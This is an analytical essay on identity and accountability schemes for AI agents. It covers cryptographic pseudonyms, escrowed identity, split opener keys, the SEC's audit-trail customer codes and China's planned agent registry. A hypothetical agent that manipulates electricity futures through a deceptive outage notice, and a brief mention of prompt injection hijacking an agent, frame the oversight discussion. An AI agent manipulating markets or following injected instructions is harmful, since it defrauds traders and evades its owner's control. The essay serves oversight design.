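Suppose the codes are computed modulo 23, with base 4 for the futures domain and base 3 for the outage register. If the foundry agent's secret is 6, its codes are 4⁶ mod 23 = 2 and 3⁶ mod 23 = 16. Each code stays the same for as long as the agent uses the same secret. In a group of realistic size, the two codes look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the secret, under a standard assumption.

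The bases have to come from a hash function because someone who chose them freely could link the codes. In the example, 4⁴ leaves a remainder of 3, so anyone who knows this can raise the futures code to the fourth power and get 2⁴ = 16, the outage register's code. With hashed bases of realistic size, nobody knows which power turns one base into the other.

These codes may protect privacy more than overseers want. No converter can translate them, so only the agent can show that two of its codes belong together. To search for manipulation across domains, the futures regulator would have to ask the opener to decrypt the identity in every record, including those of agents under no suspicion, and compare the results. Escrowed identity is therefore suited to use after overseers have found a suspicious pattern, and they would still need a converter or vault to find it.

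Camenisch and Lysyanskaya offer an intermediate option they call local revocation. The opener recovers the user's pseudonym at the organisation that issued the credential, but the user's name stays hidden. If the outage register required a credential from the futures exchange, the opener could link one suspicious notice to the agent's futures record without revealing who owns the foundry.

### Protection against false accusations

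A scheme is non-frameable if even the issuer, the opener and other users working together cannot attribute an action to a principal whose key did not sign it.

With keyed hashes and tokens, the exchange attaches the code to each record, so a dishonest clerk could file a stranger's trade under the foundry agent's code, and the entry would look like any other. If every entry needed a signature, the clerk would also need the owner's secret x. Kilian and Petrank note that, in the Camenisch-Stadler scheme, the issuer and the escrow agent cannot forge a member's signature even together, because neither learns the member's secrets. A registration office that generated secrets for owners as a convenience would remove this protection.

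Overseers, by contrast, need every valid signature to be traceable to a member. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi (2003), in *Foundations of Group Signatures*, define this as full traceability. If members pool their keys, any valid signature they make must be traceable to one of them, even if they also have the opening key.

A dishonest opener could also accuse the wrong person by reporting a false result. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's description, the opener returns only the decrypted Y. A court should therefore demand a zero-knowledge proof of correct decryption, which the court could check without seeing the opener's key.

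Non-frameability doesn't guarantee that the owner intended every order signed with their key. If someone uses prompt injection to trick the foundry agent into placing an order, the owner's key still signs it. A thief who copies the key can also sign orders with it. An opened record is good evidence of which key signed, but investigators must still find out who controlled the key.

Owners might also lend their keys on purpose. To discourage this, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya propose that organisations publish encrypted copies of each user's other secrets, which anyone who has the user's x can decrypt. A user who lends one credential therefore lends all of them. This makes sense for people, who can keep a secret in their heads or on a card, but one successful attack on an AI agent's software would give the attacker its owner's entire identity in the system.

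### Dividing the opener's key

Several bodies can share the opener's key so that none of them can open a record alone. The usual method, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, encodes the key in a line and gives each body one point on it. Any two bodies can combine their points to find the line and recover the key, but a single body cannot, because any number of lines pass through one point.

Suppose the opener's key is 11, any two of three holders should be able to use it, and the arithmetic is modulo 17. Whoever sets up the system picks a random slope, 5, which gives

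f(x) = 11 + 5x

The court receives f(1) = 16, the data-protection authority receives f(2) = 21 mod 17 = 4, and the registration office receives f(3) = 26 mod 17 = 9. Nobody receives the key, f(0).

If the court and the data-protection authority agree to open a record, they subtract 16 from 4 to get the slope, −12, which is the same as 5 modulo 17. They then go back one step from the court's share by subtracting the slope, which gives 16 − 5 = 11.

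From its own share, the court knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. A key of 0 would require a slope of 16, a key of 1 would require a slope of 15, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible keys. Because the slope was random, the court's share doesn't make any key more likely than another, however much computing power the court has.

The holders can open a record without reassembling the key. The key equals twice the court's share minus the data-protection authority's share, which is 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, or 11 modulo 17. The court and the authority each raise the first number in the encrypted identity to the power of their own share. Squaring the court's result and dividing it by the authority's gives the same answer as using the whole key. A similar method can be used at the start so that no one knows the key even then.

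Earlier proposals divided users' own secret keys, which are more dangerous to share than the opener's key. *Failsafe Key Escrow* (Kilian and Leighton, 1994) describes a system in which trustees held shares of each user's key and could rebuild it after a court order. Trustees who conspired could read that user's messages. Holders of the opener's key could reveal who owns the foundry agent, but they could not place orders in its name.

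Camenisch and Lysyanskaya use the same arithmetic to punish people who use a single-use credential twice. Each use reveals one point on a line whose slope is the user's secret x, so a second use reveals x. An AI agent could do this by accident if its owner restored it from a backup, because the restored copy would have no record of using the credential.

### The case against built-in access

In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys it would hold in escrow so that police with legal authorisation could read messages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) that any such system would be less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption. When British and American leaders again called for similar access, most of the same experts concluded in *Keys under doormats*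 (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that such access would now do more damage.

Both papers are mainly about access to messages, whereas an opener recovers only names. The 1997 paper found no legitimate reason to escrow signature keys, and a scheme like Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's leaves those keys with their owners. But the 2015 paper extends its warning to systems that give access to unencrypted data, which would include a database of linked agent records. Three of that paper's concerns also apply to the opener.

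The opener's key would be a concentrated target. Abelson and colleagues point out that in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the lawful-access interface in a Vodafone telephone switch to tap the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months. Dividing the key between two institutions is a good defence against theft because an intruder would have to break into both. According to the 1997 paper, however, dividing a key at least doubles the cost, and both the reassembled key and the systems that assemble it create new weaknesses. The holders can avoid reassembling the key by combining only their results, but they still need a system for coordinating requests.

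The 1997 paper discusses rules that would have required access within two hours, day or night, and the 2015 paper argues that rapid access makes dividing keys impractical. An overseer of AI agents can usually wait longer. For example, the futures exchange can freeze the foundry agent's account under its code while the key holders examine the request.

Dividing the key does not protect against a forged request that every holder believes. In 1997, when more than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies might have sought keys, Abelson and colleagues warned that someone who stole an officer's signature key could forge requests in the officer's name. To guard against this, each holder would have to confirm an order with the court separately. Division also fails once a thief has two shares, which would open old and new records. The holders could limit the loss by creating a new key every year and destroying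 the old shares when the law no longer requires the records.

Dividing the key worsens the second concern, complexity. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the system behind the Clipper chip, but researchers still found several flaws in it after its release. The NSA later found security problems in every telephone switch that manufacturers submitted to it for testing under the wiretapping rules. Openers of agent records would have an easier job than the proposed key-recovery centres, which would have dealt with thousands of products and potentially hundreds of billions of keys. Kilian and Petrank's escrow agent takes no part in ordinary transactions and could keep its equipment in a bank vault between requests. Still, three holders need three secure systems and a safe way to replace a lost share, and every service that records agents' actions would have to check the proofs correctly.

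The third concern is that giving one body access sets a precedent for others. Abelson and colleagues expected other countries to follow if Britain forced foreign companies to give its police access, and asked whether a British developer whose app had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access too. Kilian and Petrank count it as a safeguard that an escrow agent can open nothing until the verifier hands over an encrypted identity. That safeguard would protect the foundry's owner less, because overseers have a right to examine the exchange's records and could collect the encrypted identities themselves.

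A divided key slows such expansion only if the holders can refuse. Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Verifiable Partial Key Escrow*, describe a common objection to escrow: an untrustworthy government could replace a trustworthy one and immediately recover every user's key. A new law could have the same effect by ordering all three holders to cooperate. Placing a holder abroad would make this harder but would cause delays and disputes over jurisdiction. The holders could at least check the conditions attached to each record to see whether a new demand went beyond what the agent's owner had accepted.

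### What the proofs cover

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya compare their system with an imaginary one in which a perfectly trustworthy intermediary handles every message. They prove that attackers who control some of the users and organisations can do practically nothing in the real system that they could not do in the imaginary one. For the foundry agent, this means that nobody can forge its credentials or match its pseudonyms by studying the cryptography. The proof assumes that certain problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, are too hard to solve. It covers the basic system, without the extension that allows opening. Boneh and colleagues prove the security of a scheme with an opener, under different assumptions and treating the hash function's outputs as perfectly random.

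Like the convertible codes, both schemes are vulnerable to large quantum computers. This weakness matters more here because every record contains an encrypted copy of the owner's identity, which a thief could store and decrypt decades later. *Group Signatures* shows that anonymity can withstand unlimited computing power, but only if members' secrets grow with the size of the group and the number of signatures. With millions of agents signing every request, those secrets would become very large.

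Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also assume perfectly anonymous communication channels. If the foundry agent connects to the exchange and the outage register from the same IP address, the two could match its pseudonyms without breaking any cryptography. The proof also doesn't cover the contents of the records, so the outage notice would still identify the foundry.

The security of a divided key depends on its holders being independent, which no mathematical proof can check. Shamir's method guarantees that one share reveals nothing, but two holders who answer to the same minister, or store their shares with the same cloud provider, may in practice protect the key no better than a single holder would.

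## Government systems that already link records by code

US regulators already use codes to track individual customers' activity in the stock market. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders and trades in shares and exchange-traded options. Each customer is meant to have a single code in it, even if they use several brokers.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, told the exchanges in 2012 to create the system and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges own it jointly with FINRA, a self-regulatory body for the brokerage industry. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), dated 13 January, says that regulators previously had to gather data from separate and incomplete systems, and that it was impractical to follow an order once brokers had split it or sent it on to several markets.

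Suppose the foundry's owner also has the agent trade shares through two brokers. The agent buys a thinly traded share through the first broker, then places large purchase orders through the second, which pushes the price up. It then sells through the first and cancels the orders at the second. The first broker has a record of a profitable trade, and the second has a record of cancelled orders. If both records carry the same code, an analyst can connect them and see a sequence worth examining. This is a smaller version of the foundry's original problem, because the records come from many firms but all fall within securities regulation. CAT doesn't cover the foundry's electricity futures.

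### From Social Security number to customer code

Under the 2016 plan, brokers would have reported each customer's name, address, date of birth, account number and Social Security number, a nine-digit number that identifies people to the US government. Exchanges, brokers and members of Congress worried about collecting so much in one place. In March 2020, in an order published in the Federal Register (2020), the SEC let the exchanges replace the Social Security number with a code made in two steps:

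1. The broker transforms the number into an interim value, using software from the company that operates CAT. It sends only this value, which the SEC now calls the Transformed Identifier, and keeps the number itself.
2. A separate part of CAT, the CCID Subsystem, receives the interim value apart from the customer's other details and turns it into the CAT Customer ID, or CCID. The broker never learns this code.

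Brokers label every order with their own code for the account. Each day the operator matches these account codes to CCIDs and adds the CCIDs to the trades, so an analyst can search for everything one customer did.

The SEC describes the two steps without mentioning a secret key. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, identifies the first step as a SHA-256 hash. The SEC says the operator can "trivially" work out the interim values of all valid Social Security numbers, which helps it check that brokers have sent values made from real numbers.

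The second step seems to work more like a vault. CAT LLC, the exchanges' joint company, told the SEC that the subsystem has to store each interim value with its CCID. Otherwise it could not tell whether an incoming value already had a code, and would issue a new one every time. A repeatable calculation would not need a table of stored pairs. However, the SEC elsewhere describes the CCID as computed from the identifier, so the method isn't entirely clear. If the codes do come from a table, that table is the most sensitive part of the system, as in any vault.

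### Whether someone could reverse it

The Forum argued in 2025 that storing the interim values undermined the removal of Social Security numbers, because anyone who obtained the values could hash all the possible numbers and find the matches. It asked CAT LLC to stop keeping the values in their current form, but did not want this to delay the SEC's other changes. CAT LLC replied that the designers had considered the risk in 2020, that the subsystem is isolated, and that only a few approved staff can get temporary access to fix operational problems. The SEC accepted this answer.

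CAT LLC's reply addresses who can access the table but does not dispute the Forum's arithmetic. The subsystem must store a repeatable value for each customer, but instead of a plain hash, it could combine each incoming value with a secret key, as HMAC does, and store only the result. Returning customers would still match, brokers would not have to change anything, and a thief would need the key as well as the table. An office designing codes for AI agents could do this from the start.

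The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade association, warned that even if nobody could reverse the codes, a regulator that learned whose code it was looking at could follow that person's trading indefinitely, at every broker, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The New York Stock Exchange, writing for a group of exchanges, argued that the codes contain no personal information and therefore pose no privacy risk. This is true of a code by itself, but not of one attached to years of someone's trades. The SEC relies on the plan's rules about access and logging to stop regulators from misusing the codes.

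A permanent code for the foundry agent would have the same defect. If the futures regulator learned the owner's name during an investigation and then cleared them, it would still recognise the agent in every later record. The registration office could issue a new code when the case closed, but it would again need a protected way to link the new code to the old one.

### Removing the names

The SEC removed personal details from CAT in stages:

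| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | The approved plan requires brokers to report names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and Social Security numbers |
| March 2020 | The two-step code replaces Social Security numbers; the year of birth replaces the full date; the broker's own code replaces the account number |
| February 2025 | Brokers may stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most US individuals |
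| 13 January 2026 | The SEC ends this reporting for all customers, including companies and foreigners, and orders the deletion of stored details |
| 27 March 2026 | The SEC approves a smaller customer database and cuts the time that CAT must keep most records from six years to three |

Because the February 2025 exemption was optional, many brokers kept reporting names while others sent dummy values, which soon appeared in about 12% of customer records. The SEC expected regulators to find it increasingly hard to tell which details were still accurate.

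In January 2026 the SEC concluded that the benefit of having names in CAT no longer justified the risk, because hackers had become more skilled and regulators could get the names from brokers fairly efficiently. CAT LLC also expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year, after spending about $5 million on the change. Better Markets, an advocacy group, objected that regulators would be slower to identify manipulators and that hackers could steal the same details from banks and brokers anyway. The SEC acknowledged some loss of efficiency but replied that the exchanges should deal with the risks they control.

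The January order also covers old data, because stored names would remain a target while becoming less accurate. CAT LLC must have those names deleted or made inaccessible to regulators. Making them inaccessible protects customers less, since an intruder might still find data that regulators can't see. Under CAT LLC's provisional timetable, regulators would lose access to the names after about three months, but the names would not be permanently deleted until 9 to 12 months after the company had moved the remaining data and checked it.

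### How a regulator obtains a name

To identify the customer behind a code, a regulator uses CAT to find which brokers hold accounts under it, then asks one of them for the customer's name, address and year of birth. The law requires brokers to answer. Many requests go through Electronic Blue Sheets, an older system for collecting trading records from brokers. According to the New York Stock Exchange, exchanges went back to it after the February 2025 exemption, using the CCID to find the right broker and account. The Forum complains that Blue Sheets contain Social Security numbers in plain text, so taking names out of CAT has moved some personal information into the older system. The SEC has urged the industry to build a replacement but has not required it to.

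The names are now spread among the brokers, so a thief would have to break into many firms to collect them all. As with escrowed identity, the regulator that reads the records depends on someone else for the name, but no court or other independent body has to approve a routine request. The broker also learns that a regulator is interested in its customer. If the companies that deploy AI agents held the names of the agents' owners, an overseer would likewise have to trust those companies not to warn an owner under investigation.

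SEC staff report that getting a name from a broker can take much longer than looking it up in CAT, although the delay does not generally hold up investigations. Starting from a name is harder. If someone reports a neighbour for insider trading, the regulator can no longer search CAT for the neighbour's name. It may have to send "scattershot" requests to brokers that have never dealt with the neighbour, which the SEC concedes could be impractical.

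A regulator that has obtained a customer's Social Security number elsewhere can have CAT convert it into a CCID. The SEC's 2020 order in the Federal Register set a condition that the system be able to convert many numbers at once. Bulk conversion saves time in large investigations, but it would also let staff with a long list of numbers identify customers without asking any broker. An office that offered the same service for AI agents could limit the number of conversions per case.

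### What linkage does for oversight

Exchanges run automated surveillance that flags suspicious trades, and an analyst can use the CCID to find the same customer's trades at other firms. The SEC says it also uses CAT to reconstruct market disruptions, follow up tips about insider trading, and identify the victims and perpetrators of fraud. Occasionally, staff can answer a question from the linked records quickly enough to close an investigation without contacting a broker.

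The SEC describes these uses but does not count the manipulators it caught because of the code or estimate how many it would otherwise have missed. The evidence is mainly the judgement of regulators who use the system every day. They are well placed to know whether it helps, but they also have an interest in keeping it.

They also acknowledge that codes are sometimes assigned wrongly. One customer may get two codes, which hides part of that customer's trading, or two customers may share one, which could lead an investigator to blame one of them for the other's trades. If a clerk swaps two digits of a Social Security number, the result may be another valid number, which the operator's checks won't catch. The SEC believes that such errors are rare for Americans and US companies.

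Foreign customers are harder to track. Someone might open one account with a passport and another with a permanent resident's number, and the brokers would send different interim values for the same person. The operator can't list every valid passport number, so it can't check these values the way it checks American ones. Foreign companies and other foreign legal entities pose a similar problem. Of the 143,793 in the customer database, 107,503 had neither a US employer number nor a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations. CAT LLC has told brokers which document to use when a customer has several, and CAT still marks foreign customers' trades as foreign.

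Regulators used to be able to catch these errors by checking names. An analyst who searched for a name and found two codes, or searched for a code and found two names, knew something was wrong. The SEC accepts that, without names, regulators will find such errors later in an investigation or not at all. Removing names from agents' records would cause the same problem, so the registration office would need its own way to test whether the codes were linking the right records.

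### The cuts of March 2026

The January order was mainly about privacy. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) of 27 March has the same main title but was mainly about cost. It lets CAT delete most records after three years. The time limit for bringing a federal securities fraud case is generally five years, so investigators will sometimes need trade records that CAT has deleted. They will have to save copies in advance or ask exchanges and brokers for the data.

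CAT LLC defended the change with figures from one of CAT's search tools. Between January and November 2025, only 750 of 38,028 requests, or 2%, concerned trades more than three years old. But those requests may have been important, because complicated frauds can take years to come to light. An exemption from September 2025 had already allowed CAT to save money by moving records to slower storage after three years and deleting them after five. CAT LLC's estimates imply that deleting them at three years instead saves only about $2 million more a year, roughly 1% of CAT's budget.

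A smaller store, the Reference Database, will replace the customer database. It will hold the interim values, the account codes with their opening and closing dates, and a few details such as the type of account and the customer's role in it. The SEC also ended the reporting of Legal Entity Identifiers and of the numbers that identify very large traders. In January it had defended keeping both because they could help regulators identify companies without using their names, but by March it had concluded that the CCID was enough.

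Regulators will also get fully linked records a day later, on the sixth day after a trade, though they can request an earlier version. The delay makes little difference for a slow fraud, but the foundry agent bought, sold and withdrew its notice within five days. An overseer with the same timetable would have received the linked records only after the agent had finished.

### Whether to abolish the code

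Some exchanges have petitioned the SEC to retire the customer database, and CAT LLC has asked brokers whether they would also support eliminating the CCID. SIFMA's members questioned why the customer database should exist once the names were gone. Data Boiler Technologies, which commented on the January changes, argued that collecting everyone's trades without consent violates the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. It wanted regulators to consult CAT for market surveillance only after finding an irregularity in other data.

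Such a rule would limit searches of innocent people's records, but it would not remove the need for a code. In the example with two brokers, public prices might show the sudden rise, but regulators would still need the CCID to learn that the person who sold at the top had also placed the cancelled orders.

The New York Stock Exchange argued that, without the CCID, exchanges would have to send brokers more Blue Sheet requests, at greater cost to both. The records brokers send back include names and Social Security numbers, so abolishing the code could circulate more personal information. The exchange would accept eliminating the customer database only after another reliable way of identifying customers had replaced it. The SEC says CAT would be much less useful without a customer code. In January it deferred decisions on the customer database and the code to a wider review of CAT, and in March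 it kept the code.

The choice depends on how much manipulation spans multiple brokers and how much of it regulators could find by other means. Nobody in the dispute estimated either. Overseers of AI agents could learn more from a trial that gave linked records to some analysts but not others and compared what the two groups found.

### Austria's codes for each sector

Unlike CAT, which gives a customer the same code everywhere, Austria gives each resident a different code in each sector of government. A central authority uses a secret key to derive these codes from the resident's registration number.

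Under Austria's E-Government Act, a government office that needs a person's code from another sector asks the authority for it, because offices can't convert the codes themselves. The authority returns the code encrypted so that only the other sector can read it. For example, the tax office could attach the encrypted code to a question for the health service, which would decrypt the code and find the right file. The tax office would never see the decrypted code, but the authority would know which person the request concerned.

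Krenn and colleagues pointed out that there is no procedure for replacing the key. This would cause the most trouble if the key were stolen, because the government would have to recode every office's files while keeping them consistent. Austria's codes also do little to stop two offices determined to combine their files, because offices that deal with citizens usually know their names and dates of birth too.

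The Austrian system works best when an official already knows whose records they need. The foundry's overseers would start with suspicious trades but no name, so the authority would have to convert the codes of many innocent owners to find related outage notices.

### Costs, and how agents differ from customers

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running CAT's central database would cost $55.8 million a year. The SEC now puts the original 2025 budget at about $249 million, later reduced to $188 million through savings. It attributes the overrun largely to growth in trading. CAT processed 154 trillion events in 2024, and CAT LLC expected that by the end of 2025 it would be storing more than 28 times as much data as the original plan assumed.

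Linking customers takes up a small part of the $188 million budget. The operator's fees for the customer database came to about $24.5 million, while renting cloud computers cost $122 million. Overseers of AI agents should therefore expect to spend much more on storing and processing records than on making codes, especially if they log everything each agent does.

The largest source of data in CAT is quotes from options market makers, firms whose software continually updates the prices at which they will trade. These quotes make up about 98% of all events on the options exchanges. The SEC had already stopped requiring CAT to link them into order histories, and in March 2026 it let CAT delete them after six months. AI agents' records also come from software and could grow just as fast, so regulators may face similar pressure to discard them.

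CAT and the Austrian system both start with a government-issued number, and a person can't easily get another. Linkage is weaker for foreign customers of US brokers because they can choose among several numbers. It would be even weaker for agents, since owners can easily start new agents.

CAT assigns codes to customers, meaning the people and companies that hold accounts and anyone else with authority to instruct the broker. An owner with several agents would therefore have one code covering all of them, like the fleet code described earlier. The foundry agent's share trades would carry the owner's code, as would any trades the owner made by hand or through other agents, so regulators could not tell which agent had made which trade. If thousands of people bought the same faulty trading agent and it began to manipulate prices, its trades would appear under thousands of codes, and CAT would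 not show that the same software had made them.

CAT has had trouble recording who acts for whom even when the representatives are human, and AI agents would make such delegation much more common. Some brokers lacked the details needed to create codes for people who trade in someone else's account, so CAT temporarily accepted a plain list of these traders' names. The SEC included this list in the data to be deleted. SEC staff had also found that search results for these traders did not always match the brokers' own records.

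Neither system has had to deal with copies. If the owner copies the foundry agent on Tuesday and both versions trade on Wednesday, the registration office must decide whether the copy keeps the original's code. Sharing the code would preserve the agent's history but hide which version made a trade. If the copy got its own code, the two could be told apart, but the copy would need a link to the original, like the one Chan and colleagues propose between an agent and its descendants.

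## National identity schemes for AI agents

CAT and the Austrian system assign codes to people and companies. Several governments now plan identifiers for AI agents themselves, and the fullest account of such a scheme comes from China. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system that ties an agent to a verified person or firm without revealing their identity to the businesses the agent deals with.

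Yifan He and his co-authors wrote the paper in July 2026, before the system's planned launch, and are assessing their own work. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped build the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for public bodies that take part. The paper reports that the system works in internal tests but gives no figures on its use, and outsiders cannot reproduce the system to check the description.

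### Tying an agent to a person

Suppose the foundry's owner registered the agent in this system as a private individual. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, already operates an online service that checks people's identities. The State Information Center, a public institution under the government's economic planning agency, keeps the records of agents. Registration and use then go as follows:

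1. The owner opens the Information Center's app, which redirects them to the ministry's app. The ministry checks who they are, partly with a face scan. It sends the Center a reference number and confirms that the person is real, but does not send the name.
2. The Center files the reference and issues the owner a digital identifier. The owner does this only once, however many agents they later register.
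3. The owner installs the Center's connecting software alongside the agent. The agent keeps a private key and registers the matching public key with the Center, which issues a credential tying that key to the owner's identifier.
4. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address in the style of an email address.
5. Each time the agent calls the futures exchange, it uses the credential to make a fresh proof that a verified principal stands behind it. The exchange checks the proof and keeps it. It sees the agent's address but not the owner's name, reference or identifier.

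A company would register in much the same way, except that the national register of organisations would check its identity instead of the ministry.

He and colleagues call this arrangement split-knowledge binding. The ministry can match the reference to a name but knows nothing about the agent, while the Center can match it to the agent but doesn't know the name. A thief would have to break into both to learn who owns the foundry agent. The reference is also a domain-specific pseudonym, because the ministry would give a bank a different number for the same owner.

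The Center holds one reference for all of an owner's agents, in effect a fleet code, so it can still combine them into a single profile, which He and colleagues admit is "one compelled disclosure away from a name". A separate reference for each agent would prevent this profiling, but would make it harder to trace or block all of one person's agents.

Registration is voluntary for now. No law requires it, and a service may accept agents that offer no proof. Registration will feel less voluntary as more services demand proof.

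### Recovering the name

If the joined records made the futures regulator suspicious, a legal authority could take the agent's address to the Information Center and order it to hand over the reference, then take the reference to the ministry and order it to supply the name. Only the legal authority would be able to link the agent to the name, because the Center would not learn the name and the ministry would not learn which agent the request concerned.

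This arrangement resembles a divided key, but no cryptography enforces the division. He and his colleagues stress that the restraints are legal and procedural. No technical control would block an improper request, and a government that can compel both agencies can identify any registered owner. They concede that a scheme requiring several key holders to cooperate would resist abuse better. They chose the weaker arrangement because the ministry's service already worked this way, and the alternative would have meant rebuilding it.

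The separation may be weaker still in police cases. He et al. treat the ministry and the legal authority as different parties, but they list law enforcement among the bodies that may trace an owner, and the ministry runs the police. A police investigator might therefore need an outside body only for the first step, because the investigator's own ministry would handle the second.

The owner would receive no notice of the trace. Neither agency could send one, because neither knows that it has helped link a particular person to a particular agent. Only the legal authority could notify the owner, and He and colleagues compare its silence with the practice of most other states. Secrecy makes sense while an investigation is open, but afterwards it mainly prevents people from challenging traces that should not have happened.

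Each agency may log its own step, but no single body can at present combine the two logs, because that body could then link agents to names itself. He and colleagues therefore say that they do not offer an end-to-end audit. They still count the two logs as an advantage over a purely cryptographic division, which might leave no records, though the logs are useful only if somebody compares them.

An oversight body could start by comparing totals, which reveal no names. If the ministry had resolved 60 of the Center's references in a month when the Center had released only 40, somebody must have obtained the other 20 improperly. He and colleagues say the system still needs published statistics, expiry dates for tracing powers, and a stronger oversight body that can demand both logs.

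The Center can also block an owner's agents without identifying the owner. Because an agent makes a new proof for every call, any service that demands proofs would reject it from the next call. This could be more useful to the futures regulator than the owner's name, at least at first, because it would stop the trading while someone examined the records. Under the current rules, the Center may block agents only when an authorised government agency asks. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

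### What a trace can prove

A successful trace leads to whoever registered the agent, who may not be the person responsible. Someone could pay or coerce a stand-in to register, and the system would correctly report the stand-in's name. Because the ministry checks each person only once, one stand-in could register any number of agents. Earlier real-name schemes produced black markets in verified accounts, and He and colleagues expect the same here. Tracing is likely to be least reliable in the cases overseers care about most, because people who plan to manipulate prices have more reason than most to pay for a stand-in.

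Sub-agents can also make it unclear which agent acted. If the foundry agent creates a helper to post the outage notice, and both run through the same connecting software, the helper signs with the parent agent's key, so the records can't distinguish between them. This does little to hinder the search for manipulation, since the shared key links the notice to the trades. But an investigator would need other evidence to determine whether an attacker had taken over the helper.

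The system also records only what passes through it, so any service that doesn't ask for proofs leaves a gap in the timeline.

The traders who overpaid on Thursday could not find out the owner's name themselves and would have to persuade the authorities to start a trace. He et al. accept this drawback, arguing that businesses could also use any private route to the name, and the system is supposed to hide it from them. This is a fair answer to victims of serious fraud, whom the police will probably help, but a poor one to people who have lost a small sum or whose complaints officials would rather ignore.

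Businesses also lose some of their own defences. Only the Center can see which agents share an owner, so a marketplace that bans a dishonest agent cannot recognise the same owner's next one, and the owner's bad reputation does not carry over to it.

### One address at every service

He and colleagues claim that the system does not link an agent to a persistent pseudonym that someone could correlate across contexts. They add that the agent's public identifier is just its address from CNNIC. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that this address is the same at every service and that services could pool their records to build a profile of the agent.

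An address used in place of an agent's name is a pseudonym, so the earlier claim is wrong about agents, but it is right about owners because services see neither the reference nor the personal identifier. If the foundry's owner registered two agents separately, the exchange and the outage register could not tell from the system's identifiers that the same person owned both.

For the foundry agent itself, the design works much like CAT's single customer code, because anyone with files from both the exchange and the outage register could join them by address. The ministry's different reference numbers would not prevent this because they never appear in the services' records.

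He et al. argue that an agent needs a stable address so that others can reach it. An agent can have one public address for this purpose without showing it to every service it calls. The foundry agent could receive messages at its public address and use a different code at the exchange. It would also need a different key there, because otherwise the two services could link its records by matching keys.

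They also concede that an agent that trades one firm's stock or books one household's appointments can reveal its principal through its actions, and that no identity system can prevent this. The foundry's outage notice is an example. The addresses, which are meant to be easy to remember, may add a smaller leak, because some owners will include their business's name if they can choose the address.

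### Whether the system has launched

He and his colleagues expected a public launch between July and September 2026. It is unclear whether the launch took place or whether they have since published any results. The results they hoped to report included how many people and agents had registered, what misuse they had seen and how often authorities had traced an owner. They also promised at least one candid account of a failure. They may not be allowed to publish some of the figures, which are government data.

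They committed to not treating a low number of traces as a success, since it might only mean that few people used the system. A high number would be just as hard to interpret without knowing how many traces were justified.

Other Chinese schemes did start around that time and are easily confused with this one. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), a trade-press report from 9 October, covers a platform that CNNIC launched with Alibaba Cloud and others. The platform relies on domain names, digital certificates and a tamper-proof log of registrations. CNNIC takes part in both projects, but IT168 describes no role for the ministry or the State Information Center, so the report is not evidence that their system has opened.

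The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs another network. It began a trial in the port city of Xiamen on 18 September, after one in Beijing, according to *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), a report in the local newspaper 厦门日报. Its services include registering agents and verifying their identities, and one of its first uses is tracing the origin of traded goods. The institute has also opened the network to outside users, according to the headline of 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

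China also has national standards for agent identity codes. Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that a conference in Beijing issued more than 2,000 unique, traceable codes to agents in important industries. The Hong Kong financial news service etnet reports in *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026) that the market regulator plans to make the standards for the codes compulsory eventually.

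That intention concerns a different scheme, but it matters to He and colleagues' argument. They respond to a hypothetical objection that their system would make the whole agent economy visible to the state, partly by saying that registration is voluntary. They add that if a law made it compulsory, their assessment would have to be repeated. The government does not seem to have settled on one method. Its digital plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards for agent identifiers but does not yet prescribe how to authenticate agents, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

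### Plans elsewhere

Other governments are at an earlier stage, and most have yet to explain who would learn the principal's name.

| Plan | What exists so far | Who would learn the principal's name |
|---|---|---|
| China's two-agency system | A system in internal tests; launch unconfirmed | The ministry, when it checks the person, and a legal authority that compels both agencies |
| Estonia's AI ID codes | A government announcement | Unclear; perhaps every service, perhaps only auditors |
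| Singapore's work on domain names | A demonstration in October 2026 | Unclear; probably the company that registers the domain, and everyone if the domain contains a firm's name |
| A national registry in Singapore | A proposal from a member of parliament | The registry; access for others is an open question |
| A common identity system for US government agencies | Plans for pilots in autumn 2026 | Presumably the government agency that runs the agent |
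| Internet standards for agent identity | Discussions in November 2026 | No decision |

Estonia wants its codes to let AI act for people and organisations within defined limits. Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity* quotes the prime minister's office as saying it must be clear on whose behalf an agent acts, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. If every service needs to know this, the foundry's owner would be named, or at least identifiable, at each one. If only an auditor needs to know, Estonia could withhold the name, as China's system does. The office also hopes Estonia will be the first country to create official digital identities for agents, but China may already have done so with its 2,000 codes.

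Singapore is exploring whether it can use the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, to identify and track AI agents. Its digital development authority has worked with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google, and in October the four companies demonstrated a way to verify agents that deal with one another across platforms. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* also reports that Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, has proposed a registry linking agents to accountable organisations and to their permitted activities.

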